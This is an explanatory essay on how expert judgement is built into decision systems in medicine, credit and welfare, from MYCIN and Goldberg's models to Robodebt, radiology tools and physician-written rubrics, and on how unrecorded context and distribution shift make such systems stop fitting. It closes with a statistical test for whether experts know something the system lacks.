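# Expert judgement encoded in AI decision systems, and how to detect when it no longer fits

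## How expert judgement gets built into a decision system

Many computer systems in medicine, law and credit reproduce decisions that trained professionals used to make unaided, such as which antibiotic to give, whether to release a defendant before trial, or whether to grant a mortgage. These systems contain encoded judgement, which is a professional's way of deciding, fixed in written rules, a fitted statistical model or instructions to a language model. A hospital or bank can then apply that judgement to thousands of cases without going back to the professional. A good practitioner adjusts when new drugs come out, a legislature amends a statute or house prices fall, but the encoded version stays the same until somebody edits it.

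Every such system works from a limited set of facts about a case, called the recorded inputs, $X$. The unrecorded context, $U$, consists of facts that the expert knew or could have found out, but that the system never receives. The outcome, $Y$, is what happened in the case. For a loan, $X$ might include the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and $Y$ might be whether the borrower defaulted. $U$ might be that the town's main employer is about to close, which the local loan officer heard at a school football match. When nobody can observe $Y$, or nobody has waited for it, developers often use an expert label instead, which is an expert's answer that they treat as correct.

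How widely organisations use such systems varies by field, and the evidence is patchy. They are routine in US mortgage lending. In a product page titled *The automated underwriting system for non-agency and portfolio lending*, the software vendor LoanPASS assumes that loans destined for the government-backed buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac go through those buyers' own automated programs. It says underwriters handle all other loans by hand, and it sells software to automate that work. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's public list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,000 entries by 2025, most of them for radiology. A listing means that the maker may sell the device, but doesn't show that hospitals use it. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes machine-learning systems as increasingly common aids to human decisions in health care and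 finance. In law and public benefits, individual deployments are easier to find than totals.

### Rules drawn out of experts

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for severe infections. Its medical knowledge was stored as if–then rules, separate from the code that applied them. A "knowledge engineer" questioned infectious-disease specialists and put their answers into a form the program could use. The chapter *Knowledge Engineering*, by members of the group, reproduces an exchange from 1974 in which a user entered one rule. The user typed that if the organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a Bacteroides. The program asked for a certainty on a scale of 1 to 10, the user typed 9, and MYCIN stored the rule with a weight of 0.9.

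That 0.9 was someone's intuitive estimate of how strong the evidence was. Specialists found such numbers hard to give, and some wanted to see the existing rules on the same question first so they could judge which were stronger or weaker than the new one.

The specialist and the engineer built the rule set by repeating a cycle. The specialist told the engineer which rule to add or change, and the engineer made the change and reran old cases to see whether it had broken anything. If it had, the two discussed the problem and started again. Otherwise, the specialist tried new cases until one came out wrong, and then they started again. They stopped once a substantial number of cases had run without trouble. The group had to qualify its assumption that an expert could always add a rule without reading the others. It also came to see the slowness of this cycle as a key problem in building an expert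 system.

MYCIN performed well on written cases. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated the resulting prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student.

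The test covered only ten cases, and everyone worked from the same summary, so the human specialists could not use anything they might have noticed at the bedside. In the notation above, the test compared ways of using $X$ and left out $U$. The standard for judging prescriptions was also expert opinion, and the experts disagreed. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the raters prescribed penicillin alone, while the other four raters wanted a second drug and marked the prescription unacceptable. Yu and colleagues attributed part of the program's success to frequent updating, because one case depended on a drug combination that only recent journal issues recommended. MYCIN was a research system, and Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had said that it needed further evaluation before routine clinical use.

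Lenders used the technique in production. In the mid-1990s, the US lender Countrywide was running more than 8,500 loans a month through a rule-based program that could either approve an application or pass it to a human underwriter. Public benefits systems draw on statutes and agency manuals as much as on people's experience. Programmers translate the legal text into software, an approach its advocates call Rules as Code. This involves some interpretation, because a programmer has to choose one reading of a phrase that caseworkers may have read in several ways.

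### Models fitted to experts' answers

Interviews are slow, and people cannot always say how they decide. Developers can instead collect a professional's answers and fit a statistical model to reproduce them. A bank could fit a model to its underwriters' past decisions to approve or refuse applications. In medicine, developers usually use images labelled by professionals.

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing how managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital assessed five tools of this sort. One of them estimates bone age. Doctors who treat growth disorders want to know whether a child's skeleton is ahead of or behind the child's age, so a radiologist compares an X-ray of the hand with the pictures in a medical atlas and picks the closest match. The tool is a neural network that takes the same X-ray and returns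 an age in years and months, with a classification of normal or abnormal. In training, software adjusts the network's weights until its outputs come close to the labels experts supplied.

Those labels are not fully reliable. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that bone age has no absolute measure to check against, that physicians use different atlases, and that the same radiologist may read the same film differently on another occasion. An accuracy figure for such a tool therefore measures how often it agrees with certain radiologists. The labels also record only the radiologists' answers, not the tacit skill used to reach them. Under US regulation at the time of the study, a hospital received a fixed version of the trained model, and any improvement needed another round of approval.

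### Models fitted to outcomes

A developer can skip the expert's opinion and fit a model to the outcome $Y$ itself. One such system is the Public Safety Assessment, which New Jersey courts have used statewide since 2017. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to score the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

Expert judgement enters a formula of this kind indirectly, through its training data. A defendant can miss a court date only if a judge let that defendant go, so the judges' earlier decisions determined which cases had an outcome to learn from. Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they exist only for the cases that an expert decided one way. The same happens in credit, because an applicant whom the underwriter turned down cannot default on that loan.

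Experts also change the outcomes that models learn from. If a doctor suspects sepsis, gives antibiotics early and the patient recovers, the record pairs the worrying signs with survival. A model trained on many such records reflects the doctor's skill, though nothing in the model shows this, and it will understate the danger for patients who don't get early treatment.

In practice, developers mix these methods. The article *Desktop Underwriter* describes Fannie Mae's mortgage program of that name as combining heuristics (rules of thumb) with statistics.

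### Language models given professional guidance

A language model can use guidance written in ordinary prose, so nobody has to turn it into formal rules or collect labelled cases first. In May 2026, Code for America, a non-profit that works on government technology, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced SNAP Policy Navigator. SNAP is the US food-assistance programme. Its eligibility rules change often and differ among federal, state and county authorities, and caseworkers have had to search several sets of documents by hand. The tool uses Claude to answer a caseworker's question about a particular case from current policy documents, with citations (Claw Times, 2026). Somebody has to keep replacing those documents as the rules change, or the tool's answers will be out of date.

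Professionals can also shape a language model by writing the criteria used to grade its answers. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, and a second language model applies them. A company that trains or selects models to score well on such a test is fitting them to those physicians' idea of a good answer, to the extent that the written criteria capture it.

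Some organisations use a language model to draft rules but not to make decisions. This follows the same loop as MYCIN but produces the first draft faster. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes four experiments in which teams at Georgetown University tested whether AI can speed up the translation of SNAP and Medicaid policy into code. LoanPASS sells a product to lenders that takes this approach. AI drafts rules from a lender's guidelines, the lender's staff review and publish them, and only the published rules determine what happens to a loan file. The same file therefore always gets the same answer, and an examiner can trace each finding to a line in the guidelines.

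### Why a copy might beat the expert

The obvious reasons to encode expert judgement are cost and speed. Fannie Mae, for example, built its program to save time, paperwork and money. Psychologists made the more surprising argument that a crude model of an expert's judgement can be more accurate than the expert.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, modelled the judgement of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted that psychologist's ratings as a weighted sum of the 11 scores. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic, but Goldberg did not use these diagnoses to fit the regressions.

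Goldberg then measured the accuracy of each psychologist and each formula by how well their ratings correlated with the diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 25 of 29 cases (86%). When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate 72% of the time. The differences were small, with an average correlation of 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas.

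The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted clinician gives different ratings to identical profiles, and a formula does not. Goldberg made this precise with an equation from earlier work on judgement. The person's accuracy is

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ is how well a linear formula can predict the diagnosis, $R_s$ how well a linear formula can predict the person's ratings, and $G$ the correlation between the outputs of those two formulas. $C$ measures whatever valid insight the person has that no weighted sum captures, such as a telling combination of scores. The imitation keeps only the linear part, so its accuracy is $r_m = G R_e$, and its advantage over the person is

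$$r_m - r_a = G R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is the gain from consistency and the second is the loss of non-linear insight. With Goldberg's averages ($G=0.68$, $R_e=0.46$, $R_s=0.77$, $C=0.08$) the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05. The psychologists had some insight that the formulas did not capture, but it added less to their accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

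Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, better than the typical formula, and modelling that average gave a slightly worse result (0.33). Averaging had already removed most of the noise. In one of the seven patient samples, the typical psychologist beat the formula, 0.20 to 0.13. Goldberg also quotes a warning from other psychologists that a formula imitating judges will reproduce any misconception they share about what a piece of information is worth. The psychologists never met the patients. As in the MYCIN trial, person and formula had the same $X$ and no $U$, so the experiment shows that a formula can combine recorded facts more reliably than a person does, but it cannot show that recorded facts are enough.

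The broader case for formulas goes back to Paul Meehl, the psychologist who had collected Goldberg's data. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals with formulas fitted to real outcomes, and found that the formula did as well or better in all of them. In a 1989 *Science* article, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl put the number of comparisons at nearly 100, with the same result in virtually every one. The argument also applies well beyond psychiatry, and *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole in Pennsylvania, where a state board considers prisoners with maximum terms of two years or more once they have served half.

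Evidence from medicine supports the claim less strongly. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that, in the limited studies available, such rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. Methods that cleared more patients of the disease generally missed more diagnoses. One plausible reason the rules rarely did better is that a doctor at the bedside has more information than the rule uses. The review looked at rules used on their own, and a doctor who consults a rule may do better or worse than either the rule or a doctor alone.

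### The broken leg

Meehl recognised that the argument for formulas has limits. In his 1957 essay *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he describes an equation that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate.

The broken leg is obviously decisive, but it is so rare that no data set on cinema-going would have a column for it. More data of the same kind would therefore not fix the equation. In the notation used here, the leg belongs to $U$, and an expert who can see $U$ should sometimes overrule a system that has only $X$.

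Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula identify too many exceptions, and lose more accuracy on the false ones than they gain on the real ones. So the broken-leg example justifies departures in principle, but whether a given group of experts departs in the right cases is an empirical question.

### Three ways for conditions to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it now handles. For example, facts that were rare may become more common. Hatherley sorts examples by cause, such as a hospital replacing its records software, a neighbourhood gentrifying, or a celebrity's diagnosis sending worried people to their doctors. To detect a shift, it helps to sort by which part of the statistics has changed.

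- Input shift is a change in how common different values of $X$ are, written $P(X)$. A wealthier population moves into a hospital's area, and the mix of ages and illnesses in its records changes. The technical literature calls this covariate shift.
- Relationship shift is a change in what $X$ implies about the outcome or the right decision, written $P(Y\mid X)$. A legislature raises the income limit for a benefit, and a household that was ineligible last month now qualifies on identical facts. Other names are concept shift and concept drift.
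- A change in the base rate is a change in how common the outcome is overall, written $P(Y)$. In a recession a larger share of borrowers default.

A change in base rate can also cause a relationship shift. Suppose a test detects 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. If one patient in ten has the disease, half of the positive results are correct. If the rate drops to one in fifty, only about 16% are correct. The test and the disease are the same as before, but a patient who tests positive is now less likely to have the disease.

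Unrecorded context can do the same. What a system learns about $Y$ from $X$ is an average over everything it was not told:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_u P(Y\mid X,U=u)\,P(U=u\mid X)$$

Suppose professors who match the profile go to the cinema with 90% probability when healthy and never with a broken leg. If one in a hundred has a broken leg, the overall probability is 89%, so the equation's 90% is nearly right. If an icy winter raises the share with broken legs to one in five, the probability falls to 72%. The equation still gives 90%, because it receives only the professors' ages and habits, which haven't changed since the autumn.

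## What is left out when judgement is encoded

The cinema equation fails for the professor with the broken leg because it has no variable for injuries. Real systems also lose expert knowledge in less obvious ways. A system may never receive a fact the expert would have checked. Its developers may remove part of how experts normally work to make the experts' labels comparable, or merge conflicting opinions into a single answer. They may also take for granted staff and equipment that other places don't have.

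### Facts the system never receives

Australia's Robodebt scheme left out when people had earned their money. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used an automated system to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings while on benefits. The system compared those reports with the annual pay figures that employers had sent to the tax office. If the two didn't match, the recipient had to go online and explain. Unless the department accepted other evidence from the recipient, the system spread the tax-office figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as real income.

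Averaging works for someone on a steady wage. But suppose a person earns \$1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then stops work to study and claims a student payment. Their annual income of \$19,500 averages to \$750 a fortnight. The student truthfully reports no earnings in the second half of the year, but the system treats \$750 as undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights and calculates a debt. Deanna Amato, who brought the test case against the scheme in 2019, was in a similar position. Austaxpolicy reports that she had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study, and that the department averaged her income over the whole year.

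Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but more carefully. According to a passage from the Robodebt Royal Commission reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, they averaged in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their actual income, and compliance officers took part in the process. The automated version kept the arithmetic but largely removed the officers, because the predicted savings depended on doing so. Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* reports that tax-office data became the "primary source" on earnings even when neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Averaging, which officials had mostly used where they had some reason to think it fitted, became the default for everyone who failed to prove that it didn't.

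The fault was easy to find. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about the averaging in 2017. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface in which Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Yet the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, three years after heavy public criticism began (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)). It wrongly recovered more than \$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging, according to the library record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. BTW Media reports that the government's March 2026 progress update still listed work on a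 framework for automated decisions as ongoing.

### Working practices removed to make labels comparable

Robodebt's designers dropped a check to save money. Developers of medical tools have left out parts of expert practice for a more defensible reason, to compare a person and a program fairly.

In 2019, Lebovitz and colleagues observed hospital managers, most of them practising radiologists, who had chosen five image-reading tools largely for their published accuracy. The usual measure was the AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. For the brain tumour tool, the managers used a similar score for how well its outline of a tumour matched an expert's.

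| Tool | Reported score | Source of the developers' correct answers | After the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Taken further |
| Brain tumour outlining | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three tumour regions | Outline by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | Taken further |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90–0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one more | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Taken further |
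| Mammogram | 0.93 (radiologists 0.11 lower) | Biopsies within 120 days | Future unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 (experts about 0.05 lower) | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Future unclear |

The hospital then ran each tool on its own cases, and all five were disappointing. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool's outline included half the scalp. Lebovitz and colleagues mostly report reactions like this one from the trials, so it's hard to say how far accuracy fell.

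To find an explanation, the managers compared how the developers had obtained their labels with how radiologists work. The radiologists who read the test cases for the mammogram tool had seen only the current image. In practice, radiologists compare it with the patient's earlier images, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. The developers had withheld the earlier images on purpose so that the radiologists and the program would judge the same material. The MYCIN trial and Goldberg's experiment had the same design, and it has the same drawback here. The developers took their correct answers from biopsies, so the restriction probably matters most for the claim that the tool beat radiologists, who were denied images they always use in practice.

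The ultrasound tool used even less information, only two cropped images, and one manager objected that it ignored clinical variables that were "so very important".

In the hospital's trials, the correct answer for most cases was again the opinion of one or two radiologists, this time local ones. A low score could therefore mean that the tool was wrong, or that the hospital's experts read images differently from the experts whose labels it was trained on. The managers suspected the second explanation for the bone-age tool, because hospitals use different atlases and methods. They also began to doubt their own labels. When they put one of their tumour outlines on the screen, they found patchy areas in it and disagreed about how they would have drawn it.

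The managers' decision to go further with three tools makes sense given this. The chest tool only reorders the queue, so a radiologist still reads every X-ray and a false alarm does little harm. For bone age and brain tumours, the managers thought the existing methods were so unreliable that even a flawed tool might help. The breast tools, by contrast, gave a diagnosis, and when a tool and a radiologist disagreed, the managers often could not tell which was right without biopsies or long follow-up. The ultrasound tool also looked likely to slow radiologists down.

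This was one hospital in 2019, and image models have improved since. But a better model would only reproduce the labels more closely without fixing them.

### Disagreement averaged into one answer

The developers of the bone-age tool averaged three radiologists' readings. If two radiologists read an X-ray as 10 years and the third as 13, the label is 11, which none of them chose, and it doesn't show that they disagreed.

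Averaging experts' judgements into one label can lose valuable information, depending on why the experts disagreed. If they were just inconsistent, averaging improves the label, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists. If they noticed different things or followed different atlases, the average hides a real choice between methods.

A single answer also leaves out how close the decision was. Suppose 55% of specialists would treat one kind of patient and 95% would treat another. The majority-vote label is "treat" for both. If new evidence then persuades a tenth of all specialists to stop treating both kinds, support falls to 45% and 85%, so the majority changes only for the first kind. The labels alone would not have shown which recommendation was easier to overturn.

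Developers of language models now pay professionals to write and apply rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, and this has produced a lot of new evidence on what is left out when judgement is encoded. For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians judged whether a model's answer met a given criterion. The reported agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, about the same as between physicians and the model that does the grading. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. That looks like more agreement than HealthBench reported, probably because HealthBench's figures are macro-F1 scores, which give "met" and "not met" equal weight, although physicians chose "met" 77% of the time.

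Borgohain and Mariathas also looked at why physicians disagreed. A separate group of physicians had already tagged many of the health questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. They split on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant context. One plausible explanation is that physicians fill in missing facts from their own experience, and so picture slightly different patients when they grade. If so, some of the disagreement that developers average away comes from context that was never recorded.

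The tags account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the remaining variation was specific to the case, and no measured feature explained much of it. About 94% of cases had only two graders, and nobody graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate stable differences of opinion from inconsistent grading.

Agreement was somewhat higher in a Chinese test, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The macro-F1 between the groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model had written the answers. Physicians also answered 285 of the cases themselves, and on average their answers met only about 10 of the 30 physician-written criteria. Perhaps good doctors leave a lot unsaid, or perhaps a good answer doesn't need to meet all 30 criteria. Either way,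 the list is a poor description of what doctors write when asked a question.

Those studies gave everyone the same criteria, but physicians who write their own also differ. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians independently write a rubric for each of 823 patient encounters, then used both rubrics to rank ten AI-written notes. Typical agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was between 0.38 and 0.57 across seven versions of the software. Ignoring ties, that means the two rubrics put roughly 69% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order. Agreement was lowest for the later versions, partly because most of their notes were good and therefore harder to tell apart.

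Shah and colleagues checked whether each rubric captured its author's judgement. Before writing the rubric, the clinician picked the best and worst of several notes. The team accepted it only if an automated grader scored the best note above the worst in all three runs. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. The clinicians said treatment plans, who had said what, and the patient's emotions were the hardest to turn into criteria. Canvas Medical, which makes the software under test, funded the work.

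Rubrics can also miss what lawyers recognise in good work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to write legal documents at three levels of quality for each of 30 tasks. Practising attorneys graded the documents both by scoring them against rubrics that other lawyers had written and by choosing the better of two. The rankings from paired choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 for the rankings from rubrics, and the choices took less than half as long. The gap is much smaller for single judgements, where attorneys favoured the intended winner 67% of the time with paired choices and 54% with rubrics. The researchers had also set the intended order through their prompts, and a client might care about other differences. Still, the attorneys seem to have recognised better work more reliably than their rubric scores showed.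 Paired choices don't record a reason, however, which makes them harder to audit or to revise when the law changes.

Experts have also disagreed in other professional tests. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged each technical document against the EU's AI Act. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.65, which the researchers thought too low for strong conclusions. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people who had written their own rubrics for the same case gave scores ranging from 0% to 100%. That range was extreme, and the graders nearly always found the automated grades acceptable.

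Developers can settle such differences before they start scoring. For *HealthBench Professional*, a later test of the same kind, three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. This probably gives cleaner scores, but readers can't tell from a score which points the physicians argued about. The plan for *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise medical evidence, is to have reviewing physicians settle their differences in writing before anyone finalises the rubrics. That written record would help anyone who later has to decide whether a criterion still holds.

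### Conditions taken for granted where the system was built

Even when experts agree, they can leave out a factor that never varies where they work. *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (Price, 2019) gives the example of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer centre in New York. Doctors there may reasonably prescribe a powerful mix of chemotherapy drugs with potentially fatal side effects, because specialist nurses are on hand to spot trouble and step in. At a community hospital without those nurses, a milder treatment may be the better choice. A system trained only on the centre's records would have no way to account for the difference in nursing.

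Suppose, using invented numbers, that the strong treatment controls the cancer in 70% of patients who survive its side effects, and the mild one, which has no fatal side effects, controls it in 60%. If specialist nurses keep deaths from side effects down to 2%, the strong treatment succeeds in $0.98 \times 0.70 = 68.6\%$ of patients and is the better choice. If 25% die of side effects without those nurses, it succeeds in only 52.5%, and the mild treatment is better, even though the patients and drugs are the same and every recorded input could be too.

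Price distinguishes treatment from diagnosis. The best treatment depends on the hospital, but whether a patient has bleeding around the brain does not. A tool's accuracy in detecting the bleeding might still vary between hospitals. If a system recommends a machine that a clinic doesn't own, staff will notice and ignore the advice. Advice that staff can follow, but not safely, is more dangerous. For example, a surgeon removing an inflamed gallbladder may realise mid-operation that it probably contains cancer. If the surgeon has the right training and instruments, it may be best to remove the cancer at once. Otherwise, it's often better to stop and send the patient to a larger hospital, because a mistake can spread the cancer through the abdomen.

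Developers have good reasons to train on data from leading hospitals anyway. These hospitals have better records and can afford the legal work needed to use them. Their reputation helps sell the product, and Price argues that it may also help with regulators, insurers and courts.

All medicine arguably has this problem, since doctors also train in leading hospitals and then work elsewhere. Price accepts the comparison but replies that people expect medical AI to tailor its advice to circumstances, which it can't do without data from a variety of places. A doctor who moves to a rural clinic can at least see that there are no specialist nurses. Price also doubts that human oversight will solve the problem, because the places that could benefit most from these systems often lack a well-trained doctor to catch the errors.

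The argument was a prediction, since Price said in 2019 that the ingredients were all present but there was not yet an actual case. The closest evidence came from related failures. One program for identifying lung cancer patients likely to respond to targeted drugs worked well in Washington state but poorly in Kentucky, partly because the two states' medical records used different language. This shows that a program that performs well in one place may not do so in another, but it isn't evidence about nurses or equipment. Price also allowed for exceptions such as eye images, which are so standardised that it may matter little where they come from.

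### Why an omission can stay harmless for years

A missing fact can matter a great deal in individual cases without affecting a system's overall accuracy. As in the cinema example, a system fitted to outcomes learns one average rate for all cases with the same recorded inputs $x$. That rate averages the risk at each value of the unrecorded fact $u$, $P(Y\mid x,u)$, weighted by the share of cases with that value, $P(u\mid x)$.

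Suppose a lender has many applicants with the same credit score, and 5% of them work for an employer that is failing. Those applicants default 30% of the time and the rest default 4% of the time. The lender's system doesn't receive the employer's name. The overall default rate is

$$0.05\times 0.30+0.95\times 0.04=0.053$$

or 5.3%. Out of 1,000 borrowers, 15 of the 50 at the failing employer default, along with 38 of the other 950. The system predicts 53 defaults and the lender sees about 53. As long as the employer's share of applicants stays at 5%, the prediction will look right every year. More data won't reveal the problem either, because ten million loans from those years would only pin down the 5.3% more precisely.

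Now suppose the employer's share rises to 25%, perhaps because its worried staff are borrowing to get by. The rate becomes

$$0.25\times 0.30+0.75\times 0.04=0.105$$

or 10.5%. The lender now gets 105 defaults per 1,000 loans, while the system still predicts 53. Every applicant has the same credit score as before, so no recorded input has changed. Neither group has become riskier. Only the mix is different.

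With just two groups, the general rule is short. Let $a$ be the default rate in the group with the unrecorded fact, $b$ the rate in the other group and $q$ the first group's share. The overall rate is $b+q(a-b)$, so when only the share changes, the overall rate changes by

$$(a-b)\times(\text{change in } q)$$

In the example, the change is $0.26\times 0.20=0.052$, or 5.2 percentage points. The change is zero if the fact makes no difference once the recorded inputs are known ($a=b$), or if the share stays the same. A developer who sees years of accurate predictions can't tell which reason applies. In the first case, leaving the fact out is safe while the two groups stay equally risky. In the second, it is safe only while the share stays the same, and nobody is measuring the share.

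The overall default rate can also change while the employer's share of applicants stays the same. If the employer closes and its former staff, still 5% of applicants, start to default 60% of the time, the overall rate rises to 6.8%.

The cancer centre is an extreme case of the same problem. Every patient in its records had specialist nurses nearby, so $q$ was 1 and the data contain no information about $b$, the result without such nurses. A clinic with no specialist nurses has a $q$ of 0, so the system is wrong there from the first day, however well it performed where it was built.

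"Harmless" here also means harmless on average. Even in the good years, the lender's system overstates the risk for 950 of every 1,000 borrowers and badly understates it for the other 50, and the errors cancel out. A loan officer who knew where each applicant worked (local knowledge of the kind lenders call soft information) would have put the risk at 30% for those 50 and 4% for the rest. Those estimates would have stayed correct when the employer's share rose to 25%.

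## Testing whether experts know something the system does not

The lender whose system never received the employer's name could have learned that its files were missing something by having its loan officers privately rate every applicant. If applicants rated risky went on to default more often than others with identical files, the officers were using information the files left out. Researchers have turned this idea into a formal test, though it is hard to apply where the expert's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

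### Why comparing accuracy doesn't settle it

The usual way to compare an expert with a model is to see which is right more often, as Goldberg and Meehl did. That is sensible if an organisation can use only one of them. But an expert can have a valuable fact and use it badly, so a less accurate expert may still know something that the model leaves out.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give a simple example. The outcome is the sum of a recorded input, an unrecorded fact and some random noise:

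$$Y = X + U + \varepsilon_1$$

The model receives $X$ and makes the best prediction it can, which is $X$ itself. One expert sees both $X$ and $U$, but notices only whether each is above or below average, and is also inconsistent. That expert's prediction is

$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{sign}(X) + \mathrm{sign}(U) + \varepsilon_2$$

where the sign is $+1$ or $-1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ is the inconsistency. A second expert ignores $U$ and predicts $\mathrm{sign}(X) + \varepsilon_2$. The model can be more accurate than both of them. But adding the first expert's opinion to the model would improve its predictions, and adding the second's would not. An accuracy table would show only that both experts lost.

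### Swapping the experts' decisions

The test that Alur and colleagues propose, ExpertTest, starts from the assumption that the expert adds nothing. In symbols, this null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\; Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

It means that once the recorded inputs are known, the expert's decision $\hat{Y}$ carries no further information about the outcome. If the data contradict this, the expert has information that no model trained on $X$ alone could fully capture, however sophisticated it was. The test has four steps:

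1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Count the experts' errors on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two decisions and leave the inputs and outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled data sets in which the experts do at least as well as they did in reality.

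If the experts used only $X$, chance determined which of two patients with the same $X$ they admitted, so swapping the two decisions should not change the number of errors on average. If they also used other information, swapping breaks the link between their decisions and the outcomes, and the number of errors rises.

For yes-or-no decisions, a swap changes the number of errors only if the two cases had different outcomes and the experts treated them differently. If the experts were right about both cases, the swap adds two errors, and if they were wrong about both, it removes two. Under the null hypothesis, these two possibilities are equally likely for each such pair.

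The pairs need to be very close matches, because otherwise the experts might simply be responding to a recorded difference. Alur and colleagues prove that the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$\alpha + \bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^L\bigr) + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the p-value threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis, $L$ is the number of pairs, $K$ is the number of shuffles, and $\varepsilon$ is the furthest that any pair's true chance of a swap departs from one half. For identical pairs, $\varepsilon$ is zero. But with 1,000 pairs, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 raises the middle term to 63%, which makes the guarantee very weak. The test therefore works best with a short list of coarse inputs, where exact matches are common. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't extend naturally to cases with many inputs.

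### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to one of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. An emergency physician decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard aid for this decision, adds up points for nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests and whether the patient fainted. It runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

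The researchers treated an admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome. An adverse outcome meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning with bleeding within 30 days of being sent home. They compared the physicians' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Adverse outcomes among those admitted, as a share of all adverse outcomes |
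|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

A threshold of 7 gives the highest accuracy, but few hospitals would want to use it, because accuracy counts an unnecessary night in hospital and sending home someone with a dangerous bleed as equally bad. About 420 in every 1,000 of these patients had an adverse outcome. The physicians sent home about 4 of those 420, and the rule would send home about 113. A threshold of 1 is a fairer comparison, since it would send home about 8 and still admit fewer patients than the physicians did.

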